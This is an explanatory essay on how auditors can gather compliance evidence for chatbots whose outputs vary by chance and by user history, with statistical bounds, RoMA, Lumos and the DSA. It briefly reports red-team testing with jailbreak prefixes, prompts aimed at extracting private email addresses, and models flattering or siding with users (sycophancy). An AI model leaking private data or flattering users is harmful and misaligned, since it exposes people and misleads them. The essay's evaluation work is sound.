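# Compliance Evidence for AI Systems Whose Outputs Are Random and Personalized

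## Why outputs differ between users and what an auditor can observe

Compliance evidence consists of the test results, design documents and records of use that an assessor relies on to decide whether a product meets a rule. Someone who tests kettles can examine a few and draw conclusions about the rest of the production line. This is harder with chatbots, recommender systems and targeted advertising, because they can give different outputs to different people, or to the same person asking twice. A claim that such a system complies covers a very large set of possible outputs, most of which no assessor will ever read.

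OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which describes how ChatGPT stores information about its users, gives two answers to the same request for help planning a trip to Singapore. The user is going there for work in July and will have a few free days at the end. Suppose Ana, whose account is new, and Ben, who has discussed his travels with ChatGPT for years, both send this request word for word. Ana gets the answer that OpenAI produced without stored information. It proposes Marina Bay, then Chinatown and the food halls, then a choice between the botanic gardens and the resort island of Sentosa. Ben gets the answer produced with stored information. It includes a day at the Mandai wildlife parks that ends with the Night Safari, outdoor plans for early morning and evening, a reminder that his hotel must have strong air conditioning, and advice to skip Sentosa unless he specifically wants a beach. Both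 answers are reasonable, but an auditor who has read Ana's knows very little about Ben's, and stored information is only one of the reasons answers differ between users.

### Where the differences come from

Chance is one reason outputs differ. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. If Ana sends her request for an itinerary again, she will usually get a different one. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes the randomness.

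In practice, a model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which the company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

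Identical requests can produce different outputs because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add. The resulting tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs too. In a test using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the better version of the routines.

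So a provider, but not an outside auditor, can remove this source of variation by accepting slower service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and model of the chips also affect outputs, and that the effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In these models, an early rounding difference can change the whole chain and whether the answer is right. If an auditor replays a logged failure and gets a harmless answer, the log may still be accurate.

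Wording is a more familiar source of difference, and it can determine whether a user's name affects the output. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for "ECE" projects while varying the name it had stored for the user. The abbreviation can refer to education or to engineering. The mix of the two readings changed with the name when the prompt asked for "5" projects, but not when it asked for "some" projects. An auditor who tests only one phrasing could therefore miss a difference between users.

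Outputs also depend on the *user context*, which is everything about the user that reaches the system besides the request. It includes earlier turns of the conversation, the user's profile, settings and location, and *memory*, which is information the system keeps from earlier sessions and uses in later ones. ChatGPT has two memory settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that one covers details the user has asked it to keep, and the other lets it draw on past chats, so an old remark about liking Thai food may affect the answer to a question about lunch. OpenAI also lists uploaded files and connected apps among the places where remembered information can be stored. A background process updates this information over time, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. The user's context in August therefore differs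 from their context in June, even if they have changed nothing themselves.

Ana and Ben could also see different advertisements beside identical answers. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that ChatGPT began showing advertisements to European users of its Free and Go plans in August 2026, and that it initially selects them based on the conversation's topic, the user's general location and the type of device.

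Finally, the two may not be using the same product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that a provider can assign accounts to different experimental groups, turn on features for only some subscribers, or route a request to another variant of the model, all without disclosure. The provider also starts each conversation with instructions that the user never sees. The researchers found no significant effect of account or request assignment across their test accounts, but they could not rule out sorting that they had no way to observe. Providers also release updates, many of them silently, as Kirgis and colleagues point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces. A test of a named model in March may therefore not describe the model with the same name in May.

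### Notation

Write *x* for the input, *u* for the user context and *v* for the version of the system, which takes in the model, the hidden instructions, the tools, any filters and the arm of any experiment. One output *y* is then a random draw from the *output distribution*

$$P(y \mid x, u, v),$$

the probabilities of all the outputs the system could give to that input from that user at that time. Ana and Ben share *x*. They differ in *u*, possibly in *v*, and in the luck of the draw.

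In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) estimate the probability of an undesirable outcome by running the same request *N* times under fixed conditions and grouping answers that mean the same thing. They estimate the probability of an answer that appears *n* times as *n*/*N*, then add up the estimates for all the undesirable answers. They concede that rare answers may never appear in the sample, and that an outsider testing a closed model cannot verify that the runs are independent, which the usual statistics assume.

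To say what counts as undesirable, an auditor needs a stated rule and a *grader*, the person or model that decides whether an output breaks it. Let the failure indicator *F*(*x*, *u*, *y*) equal 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The grader has to know *x* and *u* as well as *y*, since some rules depend on who is asking: an advertisement for whisky may be acceptable for an adult and forbidden for a child. The probability that one user's request produces a failure is

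$$p(x,u,v) = \sum_y F(x,u,y)\,P(y \mid x,u,v),$$

and the *failure rate* is the average of that probability over a stated population *D* of inputs and users:

$$R_D(v) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim D}\,[\,p(x,u,v)\,].$$

A system's failure rate depends heavily on *D*. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model look for harmful gender stereotypes in pairs of ChatGPT answers. Over random English prompts, the rate was below 0.1% for every model they studied. For story-writing prompts alone, the mean rating for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%. The system was the same for both figures, and only the population differed. A failure rate is close to meaningless without its population, and so is a claim without its *input domain*, the set of inputs, users and conditions it covers.

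The sources of variation fall into place as follows.

| Source of difference | Place in the notation | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Spread of *P* | Repeat the request and count |
| Server load and hardware | Spread of *P* | Repeat at different hours, without seeing the cause |
| Wording | *x* | Choose it and vary it |
| History, memory, profile, settings, location | *u* | Switch features off or build up a test account, without seeing other people's contexts |
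| Hidden instructions, experiments, updates | *v* | Record the date and the model name on display |

### Three claims an auditor might make

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. For a system with random and personalized outputs, "it complies" could mean at least three things, and evidence that is more than enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

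The most modest claim is about the average interaction, for instance that at most 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule (*R* ≤ 0.001). To support it, the auditor needs a population that matches real use, a random sample from that population, a reliable grader, and an allowance for sampling error. The auditor does not need to know who the users are. Heavy users count for more than light ones because the average is taken over interactions, not people.

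An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of users. Suppose one group accounts for 1% of interactions and gets failures 5% of the time, while everyone else gets them 0.05% of the time. The overall rate is just under 0.1%, so the system would pass a 0.1% limit even though the small group gets failures 100 times as often as other users. A random sample of 3,000 interactions would include about 30 from that group, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that none of those 30 would be a failure.

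A claim about each identified group closes that gap by requiring the limit to hold for every group on a list. The auditor then has to know which group each user belongs to, which many services do not record and many users would rather not disclose. The auditor also needs a large enough sample from each group, so the total sample grows with the number of groups. If the system fails people who share a trait that nobody listed, the claim can be true while the harm continues. Equal failure rates also do not establish equal treatment. For that, the auditor needs a *counterfactual test*, which changes one attribute of the user, holds the rest fixed and compares the two output distributions.

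Many people will take "compliant" to mean that the probability of failure stays below the limit for every user, in every context within the input domain. If this is true, the limit also holds for every group and for the average, but a limit that holds for groups or on average may not hold for every user. Sampling users cannot establish the claim alone, because people outside the sample may have contexts unlike any inside it, and contexts keep changing. Establishing it requires an argument based on how the system is built. For example, if every output has to pass through a filter that blocks a listed item, and the filter works the same way whatever the user's history, then testing the filter provides evidence about users who were not tested. This helps with failures precise enough for a filter to catch, but much less with failures such as bad advice.

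Guaranteeing that no user will see a failure requires a failure probability of zero, so it is a stronger claim than a low failure rate for every user. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, a user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

### What an auditor can reach

Writers on auditing usually classify access by how much of the system the auditor can see, but their categories differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) classes the provider's logs, source code and training data as "outside-the-box" access, and reserves "gray-box" for partial views of the model's operation, such as its sampling probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means access to the logs and hidden instructions but not the model's internals. It is therefore clearer to name the specific kind of access,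 such as access to logs, than to use these labels.

An auditor who opens accounts and types in requests is testing the public product that Ana and Ben use, but a fresh account has a context like Ana's, not Ben's. ChatGPT's temporary chats, which do not use memory according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, give a clean baseline by removing the context that distinguishes Ben. An auditor can create a *synthetic user* by inventing a profile and a history, and then has to justify those choices. Providers also limit query volume. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 queries per three-hour window, or 1,200 a day, to stay within those limits, and they warn that terms of service may forbid automated browsing altogether.

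Most researchers prefer to use the developer interface, or API, through which programs send requests directly to a model. It is fast and gives control over settings such as temperature, but it bypasses much of the product. To measure the effect, Wang, Baumann and colleagues put identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat product, five times each, within seconds of each other and with personalization switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat product, and answers to a repeated question were less consistent. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat product on a measure of how well a model avoids simply siding with the user.

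The researchers then tried to reproduce the product from outside. For five systems, they could add versions of the hidden instructions that had circulated publicly, which changed the average size of the accuracy gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same underlying model, so the study offers limited evidence about causes. This limitation matters little to an auditor, because if the routes do lead to different models, testing through only one could mean testing the wrong version.

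Provider logs come closest to the population *D* because they hold the requests people actually sent. Eloundou and colleagues used them to study millions of ChatGPT conversations, replaying a user's opening message as though it came from someone with a different name. They replayed only opening messages because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Because of privacy restrictions, software removed personal details before a language model did most of the reading, and outsiders cannot directly reproduce the results. Logs also cover only past use, so they contain few examples of what users will try after the next new feature. They do not record what people did with the answers.

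Users can supply their outputs to an auditor. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste set questions into their own accounts and paste the answers into a survey. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the developer interface and in 35% of the answers that users received. Without the provider's help, this is the only way an outsider can see the effect of users' real contexts. But the auditor can't identify the cause, because they receive each user's answer without the stored notes behind it. With one answer per person, the auditor also can't separate differences between users from random variation in each user's outputs, and part of the drop from 93% to 35% may come from the chat product rather than users' histories. The study used only 13 questions because participants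 dropped out of longer surveys, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who do not.

Internal documents, such as design specifications, source code, change records and the provider's own test results, can show which versions were live in a given week and which filters every output must pass. They therefore bear on claims about every user in a way that a collection of outputs cannot, however large. But the running system may not match its documentation, and outsiders rarely get to read these documents. Brundage and colleagues report that third parties often have only query access through a developer interface, at the developer's discretion, and an external regulator called in after an incident typically begins with only inputs and outputs. The provider's staff can also miss behaviour that appears only in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that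 no single actor has complete visibility. This seems right, so most compliance claims will have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### Four views on what should count

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, making it the first AI chatbot in that tier (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Services in that tier must undergo independent audits every year, and the new duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). What the audit must cover is still unsettled. The decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*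 that the ordinary chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

There are four competing views on what an auditor should ask for. Supporters of sampling want a random sample of interactions, a grader, and a certified upper limit on the failure rate that accounts for sampling error. Supporters of testing in users' own contexts argue that a failure rate measured on blank accounts doesn't describe any particular user, so tests must use real histories and vary personal attributes one at a time. Supporters of live monitoring distrust any test that ends before the product changes. They would repeatedly measure the outputs that real users receive and set a rule for raising an alarm. Supporters of certified procedures and design limits argue that no number of outputs can cover every user. They would have the assessor certify how the provider builds, tests and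 changes the system, along with firm limits on what the system can do.

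## The case for certifying a failure rate by sampling

Supporters of sampling argue that an auditor can assess a chatbot even though nobody can predict what it will write next. Levy and Katz note in *RoMA* (2021) that jet engine manufacturers estimate how often their engines fail and use the figure to argue that the system as a whole is safe. An auditor can likewise estimate an upper limit on a chatbot's failure rate by sampling its outputs, without access to the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

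Supporters of certifying a failure rate also argue that no stronger guarantee is available. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no input in a given region causes a failure, needs full access to the weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that it becomes impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models accept such varied prompts that some will always lead to a biased answer. A *certificate* is a recorded statement by an assessor that a named version of a system meets a stated requirement within a stated input domain. On this view, a certificate of zero failures would be false for every chatbot, so a certificate has to state a failure rate.

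### Setting a limit, then testing against it

Levy and Perl published a two-stage procedure in April 2026. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of variation in wording, formatting or sensor noise that the system must handle. Then a tester samples the system and computes an upper limit *U* on its failure rate within that domain. The system passes only if *U* ≤ δ.

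The first stage is a value judgment that testing cannot make, and Levy and Perl want it to be recognized as a value judgment. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. Similarly, when a society sets a speed limit, it accepts that some accidents will still happen, because people also want to get around.

Once the limit is public, the second stage becomes a measurement. The developer cannot choose the limit after seeing the result, and critics can dispute the limit and the measurement separately. Levy and Perl contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not give an acceptable failure rate, so companies respond with documents about their procedures. Levy and Perl write that such documents make "no falsifiable claim about system behaviour". A certified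 failure rate is a falsifiable claim, and an outsider who can query the same version of the system can check it.

### How a sample limits a rate

Suppose an auditor draws *n* requests at random from the population that the claim covers and sends each to the system, and a grader marks *k* of the outputs as failures. If the draws are independent and the true failure rate is *R*, the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer is

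$$\Pr(K \le k \mid R) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} R^{i} (1-R)^{n-i}.$$

This probability shrinks as *R* grows. The auditor finds the value of *R* at which it has fallen to 5% and calls that value *U*. If the true rate were above *U*, a sample with so few failures would turn up less than 5% of the time. *U* is therefore a 95% *confidence bound*, a limit computed from a sample by a method that holds for the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. Statisticians call it the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two who published it in 1934. Software can compute it directly from the beta distribution, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does to limit the share of attacks that an automated filter misses:

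$$U = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(0.95;\; k+1,\; n-k).$$

If the auditor sees no failures, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation is easy to solve by hand:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, which is close to −3. For 3,000 outputs with no failures, the exact formula gives 0.0998%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The formula does not depend on the number of users, so 3,000 random requests support the same statement about a service with a thousand users as about one with a billion.

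Now suppose the grader finds two failures among the 3,000 outputs. The observed rate is 0.067%, which is below a limit of 0.1%. To find the upper limit, the auditor solves

$$(1-U)^{3000} + 3000\,U(1-U)^{2999} + \tfrac{3000 \cdot 2999}{2}\,U^2(1-U)^{2998} = 0.05,$$

which gives *U* ≈ 0.21%. The system fails the test, because two failures in 3,000 would not be surprising even if the true rate were nearly twice the limit. To pass with two failures, it would have needed a sample of about 6,300.

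Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives another upper limit. It applies to the average of any independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1, including scores such as 0.37 as well as plain failures and successes. If $\hat R$ is the sample average, then

$$\Pr(R \ge \hat R + t) \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

and setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

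For 3,000 outputs the margin is 2.23 percentage points, however few failures the auditor finds. The formula takes no account of how much the measurements vary, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which half the outputs are failures. When failures are rare the price is high:

| Failures in 3,000 outputs | Observed rate | Exact binomial limit (95%) | Hoeffding limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.23% |
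| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 2.30% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 2.57% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.35% | 3.23% |

For outputs that either pass or fail, an auditor certifying a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 1.5 million clean outputs with Hoeffding's inequality but 2,995 with the exact bound. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares Hoeffding's inequality with two other methods that also accept fractional scores. In 3,580 paired comparisons at strict targets, those two methods certified every configuration that Hoeffding's inequality certified, and some others. Levy and Perl, who use Hoeffding's inequality in their own procedure, call its bounds "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

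Many good systems fail even when the test uses the exact bound. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean outputs in a row. Most retests of this system would fail even though its certificate was correct, which complicates Levy and Perl's claim that a retest either confirms or defeats the original certificate. To prove a certificate wrong, a critic needs a *lower* limit on the failure rate that is above δ. The same method gives a lower limit, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this limit is zero when a sample has no harmful outputs, and a lower limit of zero is true of any system.

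Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. A system whose failure rate is just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test. A developer who submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Levy and Perl recommend that developers retrain and retest as part of their normal release cycle, so the authority would also have to count the attempts and require more confidence as the number grows.

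### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Counting failures takes a long time when failures are rare. Levy and Katz developed RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to estimate the failure rate from a smaller sample. They designed it for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several categories and give every category a confidence score. The method uses near misses. If a network never mistakes the slightly altered pictures of a cat in a sample for a dog, but often gives "dog" a score of 45%, it would probably make that mistake in a larger sample.

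The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one image and make many copies, usually 1,000, altering each at random by no more than a set amount.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest score that each gives to a wrong category. A copy is a failure if this score exceeds a threshold such as 60%.
3. Check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using a statistical check called the Anderson–Darling test. If they do not, reshape them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
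4. Work out how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average score, and read the probability of exceeding it from the normal curve.

In a worked example, Levy and Katz altered one image 10,000 times. The wrong-category scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, and a normal curve has roughly 96% of its area below that point, so the estimated probability of failure is about 4%. This is a best estimate for a single image and does not account for sampling error.

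*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method to whole categories and added an error margin. The tool draws a set of images from a category, discards those the network gets wrong, runs RoMA on each of the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the average is off by more than an allowed error. The researchers tested a network with 100 images in each of ten categories. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and the calculated chance of exceeding the allowed error of five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category.

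These results are weaker as certificates than they look. A score of 99.52% means an estimated failure rate of 0.48%, and adding the five-point margin brings the upper limit to about 5.5%. Even that margin depends on a generous choice of range. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range, fixed in advance, that must contain all the scores, but the researchers set theirs from the data, at five standard deviations on either side. With 0 to 1, the only range certain beforehand, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of 100 images overstating the score by five points or more is at most 61%. The calculation also treats each image's RoMA score as exact.

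The tool also discards images that the network misclassifies before any alteration, so its failure rate excludes those mistakes. In the experiment, the network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images. For a regulator who wants to know how often a product fails, these mistakes could matter more than the failures the tool measures.

The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from networks small enough to analyze exactly. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input range into regions and determines which are safe. On six small synthetic networks, the two methods differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. Exact Count took up to an hour on these six and had not finished after 24 hours on a seventh synthetic network or on any of five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance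 system.

Levy and Perl say this confirms that statistical verification can provide the accuracy that critical systems need. But the true failure rates of the six networks ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%. An error of one percentage point is small at those rates, but it is ten times a limit of 0.1%. For the aircraft networks, where failures are rarer, there was no exact rate to compare the estimates with.

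To show the full procedure at work, Levy and Perl describe an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The regulator adopts aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour and divides it like a budget among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, weighting each condition by how often it occurs:

$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta.$$

The developer would then apply gRoMA to pedestrian images with each kind of disturbance, and retrain the system on whichever condition exceeded its share. The example is only an illustration. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rates from a vehicle, and they list a test on a deployed system as future work. The example also omits several steps, including how to convert between the limit, which applies to an hour of driving, and gRoMA's estimate, which applies to an altered image. Even if the limit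 applied to each image, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 10¹⁸ images.

RoMA also needs a confidence score for every possible category, which is a drawback for chatbots. A chatbot returns free text, and its grader may report only whether the text breaks a rule, not how close it came. The exact binomial bound suits chatbots better because it needs only the grader's verdicts. However, the auditor must draw requests independently from a single, well-defined distribution, which is harder than it sounds.

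### Turning a rule into random prompts

Most safety tests use a fixed list of prompts that someone wrote or collected. Because these prompts are not a random sample, the number of failures does not bound the failure rate over any larger population. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a programming language in which the tester has to state the prompt distribution before sampling from it.

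A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. To test three-turn conversations, for example, the tester enters several thousand questions that invite harmful answers and links those with similar meanings. The program picks a first question at random, then a linked question that it has not yet used, then another. It sends them to the model in order, including the conversation so far each time. A grader checks the answers, and the conversation is a success if all three are safe. The program repeats this as many times as the tester specifies, always from the same starting state, and passes the results to a statistical method such as the exact binomial bound. The tester can weight the items so that common situations come up more often.

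Counting whole conversations keeps the samples independent, because an answer depends only on earlier answers in the same conversation. The alternative is to bound the risk of each turn and multiply the resulting guarantees, but *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that this simple bound weakens exponentially with conversation length. A 99% guarantee per turn falls to about 61% over 50 turns.

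The need for independent samples also restricts the tools an auditor can use. Chaudhary and colleagues require a language model used as a grader to start a new session for each output, because remembering earlier outputs might change how it judges later ones. Likewise, if a chatbot under test stores memories between sessions, its answer to the hundredth request may depend on the first 99. The auditor can restore independence by switching memory off or opening a new account for each request, but the test then covers only users with no history.

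*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses conversation graphs of this kind to test models for "catastrophic" answers, such as instructions for making explosives or toxins. In one version, the questions follow links at random. In another, the conversation has to end close to a harmful target. A third tends to move towards the target after an answer and away from it after a refusal. For the worst model, the 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations in the distribution that produce a catastrophic answer had a lower limit as high as 70%. Sampling can therefore establish that a system exceeds a limit on its failure rate, as well as that it stays within one.

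Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues applied the same statistics to bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman" and share a random prefix, often built from known jailbreaks. A detector compares the answers, and the certificate bounds the probability that a random set gets unbiased answers. This extends sampling to counterfactual tests, but the attribute has to appear in the prompt, and in a personalized product it may be in the user's history instead.

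The privacy experiment in *Lumos* shows how much a certificate depends on its details. Chaudhary and colleagues asked models to continue ten passages from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, each cut off just before someone's email address. For every passage, the program drew 50 random prefixes designed to make the model reveal private information. A separate tool, Beaver, calculated limits on the probability that the model would not reveal an address, taking into account all its possible answers rather than just one. For Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, the certified lower and upper limits averaged 52% and 76% over the ten passages. From the upper limit, the researchers conclude that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under such prompts. For Llama 3.2 3B, the limits averaged 39% and 90%.

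When Chaudhary and colleagues instead took one ordinary answer per prompt and applied the exact binomial method, the interval for both models was 94% to 99%, which put the chance of a leak at no more than 6%. They explain that ordinary sampling uses the model's default settings for choosing words, whereas Beaver's calculation covers every possible answer. Both figures can be correct because they describe different output distributions. For a company that deploys the model with its default settings, the lower leak rate is closer to what users would experience, but it would no longer apply if the company changed those settings. The 24% also needs care because the 95% confidence applies to each passage's certificate separately, not to the average of the ten.

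### What a certificate leaves out

An upper limit holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. In clear weather, 200 samples put the probability of a correct answer between 78% and 88%. In heavy rain, the interval was 3% to 10%. A certificate based on the clear-weather scenes would be statistically valid but would not reveal the high failure rate in heavy rain.

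Levy and Perl accept this limit, and their certificate covers only the input domain ε. They propose a monitor that detects when conditions leave the domain and triggers a safe fallback, and they require a new test whenever the developer materially changes the system or its use. This approach suits a car, which can detect heavy rain and slow down. It is less clear how a chatbot would detect that a user's history is unlike any in the test sample, or what it should do then. Refusing to answer would be safe, but it may itself be a failure for someone who needs help. The approach also assumes that ε describes actual use, and choosing a test population that does so is a large problem.

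RoMA's certificates also exclude deliberate attacks. Levy and Katz consider random disturbances, such as scratches on a lens, more realistic for widely deployed systems than inputs crafted by an adversary. That is hard to accept for a public chatbot, which some users will try to break every day. The conversation graphs partly meet this objection by sampling from a distribution of attacks. But real attackers keep and share whatever works, so a determined user may succeed far more often than a random attack would.

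The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution is a problem for RoMA in particular. Levy and Katz found that fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images produced normal scores before the transformation. After it, the procedure returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other, but typing errors produced scores that were not normal even after the transformation.

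Levy and Perl reply that the procedure checks the assumption and stops when the check fails, so it should not issue a certificate based on a false assumption. They add that the estimates can be accurate even when the assumption fails, as with typing errors, where the method gave 94.44% and 93.94% for the two versions and exhaustive testing gave 94.61% and 93.84%. If the check fails, the tester can also test every possible input, if there are few enough, or narrow the input domain until the scores become normal, for instance by certifying word substitutions instead of typing errors.

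The agreement on typing errors is encouraging, but the failure rate there was above 5%, and Levy and Perl say that such results cannot support a formal certificate. Narrowing the domain produces a valid certificate, but for a different claim, and real users make typing errors. The check also does not settle what happens at very low rates. A sample of 1,000 scores rarely extends much more than three standard deviations from its average. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six standard deviations, where the sample contains no scores to check, so a curve that fits well in the middle may be badly wrong there.

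The case for sampling does not depend on RoMA. The exact binomial bound makes no assumption about how scores are distributed, and it applies to any system whose outputs a grader can sort into failures and successes. It requires a large sample when the permitted failure rate is very low, and a grader whose own mistakes do not distort the count. Levy and Perl call for research into methods that, like this bound, do not depend on a particular distribution.

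Critics may object that the procedure leaves the hardest question, what failure rate δ is acceptable, to an authority. Levy and Perl reply that this is deliberate. They argue that a developer who decides a system is ready for release has already accepted some failure rate, usually without stating it, whereas their procedure cannot start until someone has stated the rate publicly. They do not say how the authority should choose the rate, only that the process must be defensible to the people the system affects. They also admit that areas such as emergency medicine have neither a record of past accidents nor a social consensus to start from.

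This is a good reply, because a stated rate is much easier to challenge than an unstated one. But the second stage involves judgment too. Two failures in 3,000 outputs give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.21% at 95% confidence and 0.18% at 90%. If δ is 0.2%, the system fails at 95% confidence and passes at 90%, so the authority has to set the confidence level too, along with the sampling plan and the grader's instructions.

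A single limit also treats all failures alike, whether the output is a rude remark or a dangerous dose of medicine. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest assigning a cost to each outcome and estimating the expected loss, and the budget in the braking example could set a separate limit for each type of failure. Either approach requires the authority to choose many numbers instead of one. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet chosen any such numbers.

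## The case for testing with users' own histories and attributes

Supporters of testing in users' own contexts accept the statistics of sampling but object that the sampled requests usually come from accounts with no history. Few regular chatbot users have such an account, and a system can pass this kind of test while serving an identifiable group of people very badly.

Suppose a service has a million users who each send one request. For 1% of them, something in their stored history makes the system fail 20% of the time. For everyone else it fails 0.01% of the time. The overall failure rate is

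$$0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 = 0.002099 \approx 0.21\%.$$

About 2,000 failures reach the 10,000 people in the small group, and about 99 reach the other 990,000.

An auditor who tests only with blank accounts will measure a failure rate close to 0.01%. That auditor has a 74% chance of getting 3,000 clean outputs and certifying that the rate is at most 0.1%, although the true rate is 0.2%. Sampling real interactions corrects this error, because 3,000 of them would contain about six failures. It does much less for the 1% of users who get failures in about a fifth of their answers. Six failures in 3,000 give an upper confidence limit of about 0.39%, so the system would still correctly pass if the authority had set the limit at 0.5%. If the auditor knew who those users were, 14 requests from them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

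These numbers are invented. Whether real systems have such groups depends on how much a user's history and attributes change the outputs, and researchers have measured this effect in several ways.

### What real conversation histories change

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users or side with them. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot for anything they would normally type into one. Each student sent between 14 and 277 queries, with an average of 90. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, but the researchers later attached the students' chat histories to new questions and sent them to five models.

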